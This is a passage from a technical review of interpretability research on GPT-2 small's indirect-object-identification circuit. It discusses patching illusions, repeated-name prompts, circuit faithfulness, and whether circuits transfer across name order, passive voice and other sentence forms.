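### Directions that can change the answer

The experiments with "and" replace the output of whole layers. Researchers who want to isolate one piece of information often patch a single direction instead. If $a$ and $b$ are a component's activity on two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length one, patching along $v$ from $a$ into $b$ gives

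$$b'=b+(v\cdot a-v\cdot b)\,v$$

The patch changes only the part of $b$ that lies along $v$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the model's answer even when the model doesn't store the information in that direction, because the patch may work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. Its hidden activity is $(x,0,x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the diagonal between the first two numbers. Because the first number differs between the two inputs, the patch makes the second nonzero. The activity changes from $(1,0,1)$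 to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The diagonal therefore appears to store the input that the network copies, although the network normally copies it from the third number, which is still 1.

Makelov and colleagues then demonstrated this on the position signal in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that carries the signal at the final "to", between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They searched the hidden units of the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and separately the residual stream after that layer. In both places, they used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to find the direction whose patching best made the model respond as if the opening names were in the other order. In the table, a 100% drop means the average preference for "Mary" has gone, and a higher figure means the average favours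 "John".

| Patched activity | Drop in logit difference | Answers changed to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

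The controls undermine the evidence that the MLP direction is important. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on anything later. Most of the direction's apparent effect depends on variation in those dimensions, and patching the entire MLP doesn't shift the model's prediction toward "John" at all. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

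The residual-stream direction passes the same checks. It is also close to the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated directions), and the S-inhibition heads write to it. The position signal is therefore real by a fairly demanding standard.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a component's natural activity usually varies partly in directions that don't affect later components, so a genuine representation will extend into those directions too. Removing that part would then weaken the representation, so the test can reject correct explanations. Their example is the third number in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues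 accept as the true carrier. Once they remove the part that doesn't affect the output, the patch from 5 into 1 yields only 1.8.

The example is less convincing than the general point. The patching formula assumes a direction of length one, but the direction that remains after the removal is shorter. In this network, rescaling it to length one makes the patch yield the full 5 and removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. The spurious diagonal also passes the rescaled test, which suggests that a network with one output is too small for the test to distinguish a real carrier from a false one.

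Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2 small. They argue that a patch that changes 4.2% of answers has failed to find any relevant structure, since their own studies routinely reach much higher figures, such as about 85% on a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components contribute to the position signal and that three that each shifted the score by half would together change the answer reliably.

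The label matters little for the question of grammar, since neither side claims that this MLP normally carries the position signal. If someone later found a "subject direction" or a "recipient direction" whose patching changed "Mary" to "John", that would show that the direction *can* control the answer. Establishing whether the model uses it would take further checks, such as patching the whole component and finding out which heads write to the direction.

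### The prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong

A feature that merely accompanies a behavior is even weaker evidence. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts and used a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream entering layer 8 to look for features that fire differently when the model fails. They report that the model was 79.7% accurate, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported.

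Wang and colleagues' 99.3% is the share of prompts on which the model scores "Mary" above "John". Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead let the model write the next few tokens and count a success only if the first word is "Mary". If the model's first choice is "the" but "Mary" still scores above "John", the prompt counts as a success only on the first measure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their result as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the 99.3% doesn't measure how often the model writes "Mary" first.

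Most of the remaining shortfall comes from prompts in which the object is "the keys", where the model fails on 42 of 45. On the other 255 prompts it succeeds 92.5% of the time, close to the 92% that Mueller and colleagues found when they scored the most likely continuation. Across five random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93.3%.

The feature that best separated failures from successes carries the label "cryptographic keys", which suggests that GPT-2 small had confused two senses of the word. The explanation didn't survive the researchers' own controls:

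- Removing the feature from the 45 prompts lowered accuracy from 6.7% to 4.4%, when it should have raised it.
- A simple classifier predicted failure as well from the raw activity as from the top hundred features.
- The feature came first in only one of the five samples.

A more ordinary explanation may be that GPT-2 small writes "the" after "John gave the keys to", because "the keys to" often continues with what the keys open, as in "the keys to the car". That would be a reasonable reading of the grammar, with "to" attached to "keys" instead of "gave", but the scoring would count it as an error. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't report what the model wrote on these prompts, so this is a guess. Listing the outputs and comparing the scores of "Mary" and "John" on the same 45 prompts would test it.

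The audit also found a feature that fires more on successes than on failures (2.75 against 1.19 on average). Its label concerns granting or offering something to others, and it responds most to words such as "to" and "unto". If the feature marks that a recipient comes next, it could help the model write a name rather than some other word without favouring "Mary" over "John", an effect the logit difference would miss. The evidence is thin, because the effect is moderate, it wasn't statistically significant in the smaller set without "the keys", and nobody removed the feature to see whether accuracy fell.

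### Parts that do other work

Many of the circuit's heads also work on text that has nothing to do with giving, which one would not expect if the circuit were a device for finding recipients. In the original circuit study, Wang and colleagues found that two of the duplicate-token heads detect repetition in random tokens. They also found that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers, including the backups, raise the score of the token that comes next in the repetition, while the negative name movers lower it.

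Kissane and colleagues surveyed all 144 heads by inspecting the ten features most closely associated with each. Only 14 heads seemed to have a single role. Head 10.2, a backup name mover, copies digits in one context and completes web addresses in another, and removing it hurt both tasks more than removing any other head in layer 10. The features of head 7.9, an S-inhibition head, mostly concern phrases used in reasoning and justification, such as "just because" and "for which". Ten features don't capture everything a head does, so the survey is better evidence that a head has several roles than that it has only one.

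The survey also found features for grammatical constructions from layer 4 onwards. Head 8.5, for example, is associated with compound phrases such as "either A or B". GPT-2 small therefore represents some grammatical patterns, but this doesn't show that it uses them to choose between Mary and John.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares IOI with a coloured-objects task, in which the prompt lists several objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. This task involves no giving. Using path patching in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model, the researchers found that the two tasks share around 78% of the attention heads in their circuits. GPT-2 Medium was much worse at the coloured-objects task than at IOI. When the researchers made inactive parts of the coloured-objects circuit behave more as they do in IOI, accuracy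 on that task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trains models only on patterns of names. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker at which the model must produce the other name. Six names give 60 such sequences. A model with one layer, one attention head and no MLPs gives each of the two names a probability of about half. With two heads, it answers every sequence correctly.

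The two heads divide the work in a way that is easy to follow. Roughly, one adds the scores of both names, and the other adds the correct name's score and subtracts the wrong one's. In the sum, the wrong name cancels and the correct one remains:

$$(\text{Mary}+\text{John})+(\text{Mary}-\text{John})=2\,\text{Mary}$$

Without any information about position, a model of the same size reaches only about 70%. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so there were no unseen sequences to test whether the model had learnt a general rule. The symbolic version keeps the labels "subject" and "indirect object", but its names have no grammatical roles, only an order and a repetition. The result shows that perfect accuracy on this pattern doesn't require language. It isn't evidence that GPT-2 small solves the English version the same way, and GPT-2 small's longer chain of heads suggests that it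 doesn't.

### From general-purpose parts to "no grammar"

The IOI circuit could still contain grammar even though its parts also work on random tokens and lists of colours. A head's behavior on random tokens shows what it can do without grammatical information. In a real sentence, the head also receives whatever earlier layers have added to each token, which may include grammatical information.

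The subject rule could depend on the same general-purpose part as the unique-name rule. A model that follows the subject rule identifies John as the subject of "gave", so it has to stop the name movers from copying "John". But "John" also appears in the opening pair, and the name movers could copy it from there. To turn their attention away from that earlier token, the model has to detect that the two tokens are the same name. A duplicate-token head detects this repetition.

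This also weakens the argument against the subject rule based on removing the duplicate-token heads. If the model identifies the subject by syntax and then encodes the name to exclude mainly by its position in the opening pair, removing the heads that supply that position would cause a similar loss. The ablation shows that GPT-2 small has to connect the two occurrences of "John", which counts against a version of the subject rule that doesn't need that connection.

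GPT-2 Medium used most of the same heads for the coloured-objects task as for indirect-object identification, yet it answered only about half of the colour questions correctly until researchers changed how some of the heads behaved. What a set of heads computes depends on the inputs they receive and how they interact. A copying head could help answer "which colour?" in one prompt and "which recipient?" in another, with another part of the model selecting the answer each time.

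Reuse does rule out the stronger claim that these heads form a mechanism dedicated to givers and recipients. Any grammatical knowledge would have to be in whatever selects "John" for exclusion, or in the parts that the two tasks don't share.

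## Prompts on which the unique-name rule should fail

If repetition alone marks "John" for exclusion, then repeating "Mary" should exclude her too, and the unique-name rule has no name to pick. Researchers have run three tests on GPT-2 small in which both names are repeated. The model prefers the right name on most of the prompts, but repeating "Mary" always makes it perform somewhat worse.

### An extra sentence about Mary

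Wang and colleagues ran the first test at the end of their circuit study. They inserted a short sentence about the recipient into their templates, producing prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". They used five such sentences, all chosen to be unrelated to the rest of the prompt. As a control, they put John in the inserted sentence instead, so that his name occurred three times and Mary's once.

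| Prompt | Average logit difference | Average probability of "Mary" | "John" scored above "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Adding a second "Mary" cuts GPT-2 small's odds in favour of "Mary" from about 35 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. The extra sentence alone doesn't explain the drop, because in the control, where that sentence adds a third "John" instead, the model does slightly better. Wang and colleagues had expected a second repeated name to hurt the model's performance because their circuit contains heads that detect repetition, and they presented this successful prediction as a use for the circuit. They conceded that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

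The same figures are evidence against the three-step procedure that "Interpretability in the Wild" says the circuit implements. A model that had only the unique-name rule would have no basis for choosing between the two names, and would guess wrong about half the time. GPT-2 small is wrong on less than a quarter of the prompts, so something other than the mere fact that a name is repeated makes it less likely to choose "John".

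Wang and colleagues noticed one relevant detail. On these prompts, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John". Neither the IOI sentences nor the comparison sentences contain such a pattern, so the analysis of the circuit doesn't cover it. The heads presumably collect two conflicting signals, one that turns the name movers away from "John" and one that turns them away from "Mary". The formula from the donor experiments allows a rough estimate of the balance. It gives 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30 when both place and name count against John, and −3.30 when both count against Mary. If the signals mix in proportion, and $w$ is the share that comes from the second "John", then

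$$\text{logit difference}\approx 3.30\,(2w-1)$$

and the observed 1.23 implies a $w$ of about 0.69. Wang and colleagues never fitted the formula to mixtures, and other heads may respond to the extra name too, so the number is only an illustration. But it does make the puzzle concrete. The second "John" would need roughly twice the weight of the second "Mary", and a detector of repetition can't supply that difference, because both names are repeated.

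### A circuit that does better than the model

In 2024, another team studied the circuit on prompts where the three-step procedure fails. One variant mentions Mary twice, by inserting "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to" in the standard example, and another mentions her three times. The model's average logit difference was 3.48 on standard prompts, 2.12 with two mentions of Mary and 1.23 with three. A difference of 2.12 gives "Mary" about 89% of the two names' combined probability.

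The prompts with three mentions are useful because they test a close relative of the unique-name rule, which is to output whichever name occurs least often. John occurs twice there and Mary three times, so that rule would pick "John". GPT-2 small still favours "Mary" on average. Counting fails on Wang and colleagues' control as well, where a third "John" added only 0.09 to the logit difference. (That their figure for two mentions of Mary is also 1.23 is a coincidence. It does suggest that the wording of the prompts matters, and not just the number of mentions.)

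The team then ran the circuit on its own. Its logit difference stayed near 3 on both kinds of prompt, much higher than the full model's. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that faithfulness scores can exceed 1 when a circuit outperforms the full model. Measured as the ratio of its logit difference to the model's, this circuit's faithfulness is about 1.4 with two mentions of Mary and 2.4 with three.

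It would be easy to conclude that the circuit handles repeated names well and that some other part of the model gets in its way. The team found a less flattering cause, which they named "S2 hacking". It arises from how the evaluation works:

1. The published circuit is a list of heads at particular positions. The duplicate-token and induction heads belong to it only at S2, the second "John". The S-inhibition heads and the name movers belong to it only at the final "to".
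2. In the full model, the duplicate-token heads also operate at the second "Mary", where they register that her name has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads therefore have two repeated names to choose from.
3. To run the circuit alone, researchers replace the output of every head that isn't on the list, at every position, with an average. The duplicate-token heads at the second "Mary" aren't on the list, so this step erases the signal that her name is a repeat.
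4. The second "John" is now the only token with an intact repetition signal. The S-inhibition heads concentrate on it, the name movers turn away from "John", and "Mary" wins by a wide margin.

So the ablation removes the competing signal before the circuit has to handle it. The researchers also decided which repeated name to keep. The circuit includes heads at S2 because they labelled the second "John" as the subject, but working out which of the two repeated names to exclude is what makes these prompts difficult. If the circuit had its duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "Mary" instead, it should answer "John". The score near 3 is therefore not evidence that the 26 heads can resolve the conflict by themselves.

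The published circuit has a similar advantage on ordinary prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* compares the circuit with the model sentence by sentence. Under mean ablation, the circuit reproduces nearly all of the model's correct answers but only about 15% of its errors. On the rest of the errors, GPT-2 small scores the wrong name higher, but the circuit outputs the right one. The researchers then searched for omitted heads to put back. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of errors reproduced on fresh prompts from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Shifting the circuit's scores towards the repeated name, until agreement on correct answers fell by the same amount, reproduced only 20% of the errors. The omitted heads therefore account for particular mistakes, rather than just making the circuit less accurate.

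Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given. The researchers kept the prompt the same but replaced what these heads read at the object with what they would have read if John had given "a snack". This corrected 107 of 137 errors that the restored heads had brought back. In most of those cases, the correction depended on a change in what the S-inhibition heads wrote. The original circuit has no class of heads that attends mainly to the object, yet in the full model the object evidently affects how strongly the model suppresses John. The researchers couldn't tell which property of the word is responsible. It might be how "a bone" relates to giving, or just how often the word appears near names.

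The 2024 team also ran a new circuit search on the prompts that repeat "Mary". They recovered every head of the original circuit (100% node overlap), and the only differences were additional connections into those heads. GPT-2 small is therefore unlikely to switch to a separate mechanism when both names repeat. The overlap is weaker evidence that the computation stays the same, since GPT-2 Medium uses most of its IOI heads for naming colours too. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares circuits in more detail. It traces one for each IOI prompt and records the signals that pass between components as well as the components themselves. The circuits cluster by prompt format, so the same heads can exchange different signals on different prompts. If extra information counts against "John" when both names repeat, the added connections are a more promising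 place to look for it than the list of heads.

### A park called Mary

*GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm*, a forum post from August 2026, describes a milder way of repeating the name. It compares prompts such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with versions in which the park is "Cedar Park". Eight templates and 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair differ only in that one word.

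The model preferred the right name on 95.4% of the "Cedar" prompts and 94.5% of the "Mary" prompts, a difference of about one prompt in 128. The logit difference, a more sensitive measure, fell by 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.84 between pairs. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.38, so the drop is probably real but small. In Wang and colleagues' test, it was about ten times as large.

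The author also measured where the heads attend. From the "Mary" in "Mary Park", the duplicate-token heads put between 0.53 and 0.57 of their attention on the earlier "Mary", about as much as they do for a repeated giver. In the control, they put almost none there. So GPT-2 small detected the repetition. The S-inhibition heads, however, still attended mostly to the second "John". One didn't shift at all, and two moved a noticeable part of their attention to "Mary Park" but still attended more to "John". The name movers still attended mainly to the original "Mary".

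These attention figures suggest that a repeated name isn't automatically suppressed, which is the author's main conclusion. They don't establish what directs the S-inhibition heads, because the author did no patching and attention weights show only where a head reads from, not its effect.

The control's lower accuracy, 95.4% against the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported, doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake, because results depend heavily on the names. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI*, another forum post, covers about nine million sentences, which include every combination of the original names, places and objects but only one order of the opening names. The model preferred the wrong name on 1.35% of them, and it did poorly with several recipients when Lisa was the giver. The average logit difference is just 0.02 when Lisa gives something to Katie, compared with about 1.8 for Lisa and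 the other recipients. None of the five rules explains this, since they treat all names alike. The control used new templates and only 16 pairs of names, so an overall accuracy a few points lower is unremarkable. The matched design protects the comparison between "Mary Park" and "Cedar Park", but comparing accuracy across tests is risky.

### Why a sentence might cost more than a place name

Even allowing for different templates, a tenfold gap needs an explanation, and a grammatical one is attractive. In "Mary was tired", Mary is the subject of a clause, just as John is in "John gave a drink". In "Mary Park", the name only identifies a park. If the S-inhibition heads attend to subjects, the second "Mary" should draw their attention in "Mary was tired" but not in "Mary Park", which matches what each study observed. On this account, GPT-2 small applies the subject rule imperfectly and sometimes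 picks up the subject of the wrong clause.

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the vector at "Mary" in "Mary Park" can't depend on "Park". It can differ from the vector at "Mary" in "Mary was tired" only because of the preceding text, which ends with "went to" in the first case and a full stop in the second. English names are usually subjects after a full stop but not after "went to", so a head that responds to this difference could be using a representation of subjects, or it could have learnt that names after punctuation matter. The second "John" in the standard example also has this surface cue, because it follows a comma.

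The place-name prompts may also raise the score of "Mary" for a reason unrelated to who receives the drink. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. In "went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", "Mary" has already followed "to" once, so these heads should raise its score at the final "to". In the control they would raise the score of "Cedar", which doesn't enter the logit difference. The small drop of 0.23 could therefore be a larger drop partly offset by this boost. Using "visited Mary Park" and "visited Cedar Park" instead would remove the boost, and the experiment would be easy to run.

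Pronouns are another possible source of the gap. After "Mary was tired. John gave a drink to", an English speaker might continue with "her", because the previous sentence has just mentioned Mary. That takes probability away from "Mary" without adding any to "John", so it lowers the logit difference even if the model correctly identifies who receives the drink. The effect is probably modest. The average probability of "Mary" fell from 49% to 36%, which would lower the logit difference by only about 0.3 if the fall is similar across prompts. The total drop was 2.32, so most of it must come from a higher probability of "John".

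Closeness to the gap can't by itself explain the difference. "Mary Park" comes right before the last sentence, whereas several words separate the "Mary" in "Mary had a good day" from it. If more recent distractors hurt performance more, "Mary Park" should have caused the larger drop.

Some of the loss may arise even after the model has chosen the right name. The forum post reports, without explanation, that the negative name movers shifted towards "Mary Park" much more than the ordinary name movers did. Copy suppression could explain this, since a second "Mary" gives the negative heads another occurrence of the predicted name to attend to. If so, part of the loss doesn't come from excluding Mary as a repeated name. Patching the negative heads separately on these prompts would show how large that part is.

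### John is always the latest name

The results so far rule out a strict unique-name rule, but they don't show whether the model relies on grammar or recency. In every prompt tested, as in the original templates, the last name before the gap is John's. The latest-name rule and the subject rule therefore both predict "Mary" when her name occurs twice, when it occurs three times, and when she shares it with a park. The 76.6% of prompts that GPT-2 small gets right in Wang and colleagues' test support both rules equally.

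Neither rule, followed strictly, predicts that a second "Mary" will hurt the model's performance, but both can explain this effect if exclusion is a matter of degree. Suppose that the model suppresses a name more strongly the more recently it occurred. An extra sentence about Mary then brings her latest mention closer to the gap, which reduces the difference between how strongly the model suppresses the two names. An extra sentence about John changes little, because his name was already the latest. Wang and colleagues found both results, and this explanation of them involves no grammar. A graded subject rule, which suppresses the subjects of recent clauses and the last one most, fits the results equally well.

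The two graded rules make clearly different predictions only in the park case. The recency rule predicts a large drop, since "Mary Park" is so close to the last sentence, and the graded subject rule predicts almost none. The small drop favours the subject rule, but only slightly, because of the possible boost from induction and because the two kinds of distractor come from studies with different templates. A mixed surface rule would also explain the result, for instance one that suppresses repeated names after punctuation and gives the latest of them the most weight.

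The patching experiments don't separate the rules either. Path patching would miss a query for the most recent name for the same reason it would miss a query for the subject. Recency is also easy for a transformer to compute, since GPT-2 adds position information to every token at the start. A prompt can separate the rules only if another name comes between John and the gap while John remains the giver.

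## Whether one mechanism serves different sentence forms

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" differ only in the order of the first two names. John is the subject of the last clause in both, so a model that follows the subject rule should use the same components for each sentence. Researchers can test this by tracing the components separately for each one. If the components differ, the model may have learnt a separate trick for each word pattern.

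Sun (2025) argues in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that a model that has learnt a procedure should use it consistently on all the inputs it covers. Sun tested this on addition in Gemma-2 2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model. Different connections mattered depending on whether the longer number came first or second, even though the order doesn't affect the sum. Accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20% between the two orders. But what counts as the same circuit depends on the correlation cut-off. At 0.6, the 64 kinds of problem formed about five families, and at 0.4 they formed one.

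### Seven versions of the task

Rai and colleagues compared seven versions of IOI in GPT-2 small and in the instruction-tuned versions of two much larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives each model's accuracy on six of them, omitting a baseline that mixes the two name orders.

| Version | Example, after "When" | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary first | Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | 98.8% | 99.4% | 100% |
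| John first | John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | 99.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Passive | Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by | 94.8% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Extra sentence | As in the first row, with a remark about Mary being on the phone before "John gave a drink to" | 68.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Three people | Mary, John, and Sam went to the store, John and Mary gave a drink to | 60.8% | 98.2% | 100% |
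| Letters | As in the second row, with "Person X" for John and "Person Y" for Mary, ending in "to Person" | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

The extra sentence repeats "Mary", so the unique-name rule can no longer determine which name to choose. GPT-2 small does poorly on these prompts, as it did in the earlier tests, but the larger models almost never fail. The larger models must therefore use something besides the unique-name rule. It could be recency or grammar.

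The passive prompts test argument structure better than Rai and colleagues intended. They say the passive keeps the giver and the recipient and changes only the syntax. But in their prompt John receives the drink, and the correct answer, Mary, is the giver. Although the roles have swapped, John is still the repeated name, the latest name and the subject, so the unique-name, latest-name, position and subject rules work as before. A model that always predicted the recipient would answer "John". A model that had learned the argument structure of "give" could still answer "Mary", but it would have to exclude the recipient instead of the giver.

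### Moving a circuit to another version

For each version, Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. They estimated how much each connection between components matters and kept the top 5%. They then scored the circuit by

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(G)$ is the full model's logit difference and $m(C)$ is the circuit's. For $m(\varnothing)$, they replaced the activity on every connection with activity from a comparison prompt, in which a random name stands in place of the second "John". A score of 1 matches the full model, and higher scores are possible.

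A circuit transfers to another version if it scores about as well on that version as the version's own circuit does, allowing for sampling noise. The researchers compared only versions that differ in one respect, which gave seven pairs per model. Of the 21 pairs, 3 transferred in both directions, 14 in one direction and 4 in neither.

The next table shows the results for name order and for active versus passive voice. The number in brackets is the score of the tested version's own circuit.

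| Circuit found on | Tested on | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary first | John first | 0.52 (0.85) | 0.86 (0.90) | 0.85 (0.99) |
| John first | Mary first | 0.55 (0.59) | 0.95 (0.96) | 1.01 (0.85) |
| Active, Mary first | Passive | 0.49 (0.52) | 0.93 (1.06) | 0.85 (0.88) |
| Passive | Active, Mary first | 0.35 (0.59) | 1.10 (0.96) | 0.94 (0.85) |
| Active, John first | Passive | 0.85 (0.52) | 0.91 (1.06) | 1.02 (0.88) |
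| Passive | Active, John first | 0.72 (0.85) | 1.02 (0.90) | 0.89 (0.99) |

In Qwen2.5, the circuit found with each name order also works on the other. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1, only the circuit from the John-first prompts transfers. Between active and passive prompts, one pair of circuits in Llama-3.1 transfers both ways, and every other pair transfers only one way. The direction differs between models. In GPT-2 small, the active circuits work on passive prompts but the passive circuits don't work on active ones, while in Qwen2.5 the reverse is true.

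Rai and colleagues offer two readings of a one-way transfer. One mechanism may include the other, so that the broader circuit handles both versions, or the two may be distinct but share some parts. Their figures suggest a third possibility, that the verdict reflects how good a circuit the search happened to find for the tested version. In GPT-2 small, the passive circuit scores 0.52 on passive prompts and 0.72 on John-first active prompts, yet the higher score counts as a failure because the John-first circuit scores 0.85 on the same prompts. The John-first circuit falls to 0.55 on Mary-first prompts but counts as a success, because the Mary-first circuit scores only 0.59 there.

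A slower method that patches each connection directly found better circuits in GPT-2 small, but the name-order asymmetry remained, so it is probably not just a product of a poor search. The John-first circuit scored 0.93 on Mary-first prompts, above the Mary-first circuit's own 0.87, but the Mary-first circuit scored only 0.54 on John-first prompts. The passive circuit scored 0.98 on John-first active prompts and 0.61 on Mary-first ones, much like the circuit from the mixed active baseline (0.95 and 0.57). The passive prompts may also mix the two name orders. Either way, the order of the opening names strongly affected which prompts a circuit worked on, while exchanging giver and recipient had little effect.

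This counts against the recipient rule, though the model could still use argument structure in ways the test can't detect. The comparison prompt for a passive sentence is also passive, so the replacement leaves any activity that represents the construction unchanged, as in the original circuit study. A good transfer score therefore shows that the same connections carry the names in both constructions, but not whether the model identifies the subject in the same way or whether it identifies the subject at all.

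In all three models, the circuits for names and for letters fail to transfer in either direction. The fourth such failure is between the three-people and extra-sentence prompts in Llama-3.1. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scores 0.56 on letters, against 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The letter circuit scores 0.60 on names, against 0.73 for the names' own circuit. The subject rule shouldn't depend on whether the participants are called Mary and John or Person X and Person Y, so these failures pose a difficulty for it. But the letter prompts also add a shortcut. They end in "Person", a word that has already occurred three times with a letter after it, so induction heads can retrieve "X" and "Y" directly. The circuits may differ because of this shortcut, even if the part that excludes the giver stays the same.

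The circuits look more alike when compared by shared connections than by transfer scores. Across word orders and voices in GPT-2 small, two circuits share an average of 57% of their combined connections, with a minimum of 47%. Two circuits found on separate halves of the examples from the same version share 58%, so by this measure, changing the sentence form often alters the circuit little more than repeating the search does. The circuits for names and letters share only 30%, and two random sets of connections of the same size would share 2.6%.

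### One faithful circuit, two mechanisms

Even if a single circuit found on all the versions together had a high faithfulness score, it would not show that the versions share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this in GPT-2 small by mixing IOI prompts with prompts from an unrelated task, sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names.

Neither task's circuit can replace the other. The IOI circuit scores 0.24 on the lists, and the list circuit scores −0.47 on IOI, which is worse than leaving no connection intact. The researchers then searched for a single circuit using an equal mixture of the two tasks. It scored 0.63 on both, about as well as the dedicated circuits (0.63 on IOI and 0.60 on the lists). Of its connections, 27% were in both dedicated circuits, 39% only in the IOI circuit and 32% only in the list circuit. The search had merged two mechanisms,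 which could not be seen from the faithfulness scores. The mixture didn't need to be balanced. When IOI made up just 30% of the prompts, the circuit still reached 88% of the dedicated circuit's score on IOI.

A circuit found on a mixture of tasks doesn't always cover all of them. In Llama-3.1, a circuit found on a mixture of addition and a task about which object is in which box scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, as well as or better than the dedicated circuits. A cruder search on the same mixture gave 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on the boxes, so its circuit in effect covered only addition.

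Wang and colleagues averaged their results over 15 templates in two name orders, so the circuit's 87% faithfulness could reflect one mechanism or several. Averaging could also have hidden any components that GPT-2 small uses to apply grammar to only a few kinds of sentence.

### A separate circuit for each prompt

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) avoids the averaging by tracing one circuit per prompt. The method starts from the components that directly raise the score of the correct name. For each attention head among them, it looks for a small set of incoming signals without which the head would not attend to the same token. It then repeats the search on the heads that sent those signals.

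This method needs only one run of the model and no comparison sentence, so Franco and colleagues could detect a query for "the subject of this clause", which path patching would miss.

They used 15 wordings in both name orders, with 100 prompts for each combination, and traced a circuit wherever the model gave the right answer. In each of three models they then grouped the circuits by similarity:

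- In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two clear families by name order.
- In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they grouped mainly by low-level differences in wording, such as "working at the" against "commuting to the", and hardly at all by name order.
- In Gemma-2 2B, neither name order nor wording sorted them well.

The clustering experiment by Rai and colleagues gave a consistent result for GPT-2 small. They sorted the prompts into three groups by which of the model's connections mattered. Most Mary-first prompts fell into one group and most John-first prompts into another, while the passives were spread over all three. In Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, the two name orders shared a group and the passives mostly formed their own. The larger models therefore process the passive somewhat differently from the active, though the difference could come from the words "was given" and "by" as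 much as from the change of roles.

The families that Franco and colleagues found are also less distinct than they may seem. The grouping was sharp only when the researchers compared the specific signals passing between components, and weaker when they compared the components or connections alone. In Pythia, the circuits for "working at" and "commuting to" mostly use the same heads for the same functions. Many of the differences are in which tokens the heads attend to, such as "computer" in one prompt and "snack" in the other.

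In GPT-2 small the difference is larger and centres on name mover 9.9. When Mary comes second, as in "John and Mary", four earlier heads add a signal to the "Mary" token that means roughly "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the match makes the name mover attend to "Mary". When Mary comes first, the matching signals are less specific and concern repeated or parallel structure in general. This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding, made with a different method, that the signal from head 8.6 to head 9.9 depends on whether a name comes before or after "and".

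The descriptions come from an automated pipeline, in which a language model summarises the texts where a signal is strongest. For GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals received a description that passed a statistical test. Franco and colleagues print two circuits for GPT-2 small, and none of the descriptions in them mentions a subject, a giver or a recipient. This is better evidence against the subject rule than anything from the patching experiments, because the method could have detected such a signal, but it still isn't strong evidence. Franco and colleagues warn that their pipeline may favour low-level descriptions, and a label such as "parallel structure" could have been given to a signal that usually marks subjects.

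### The task in Chinese

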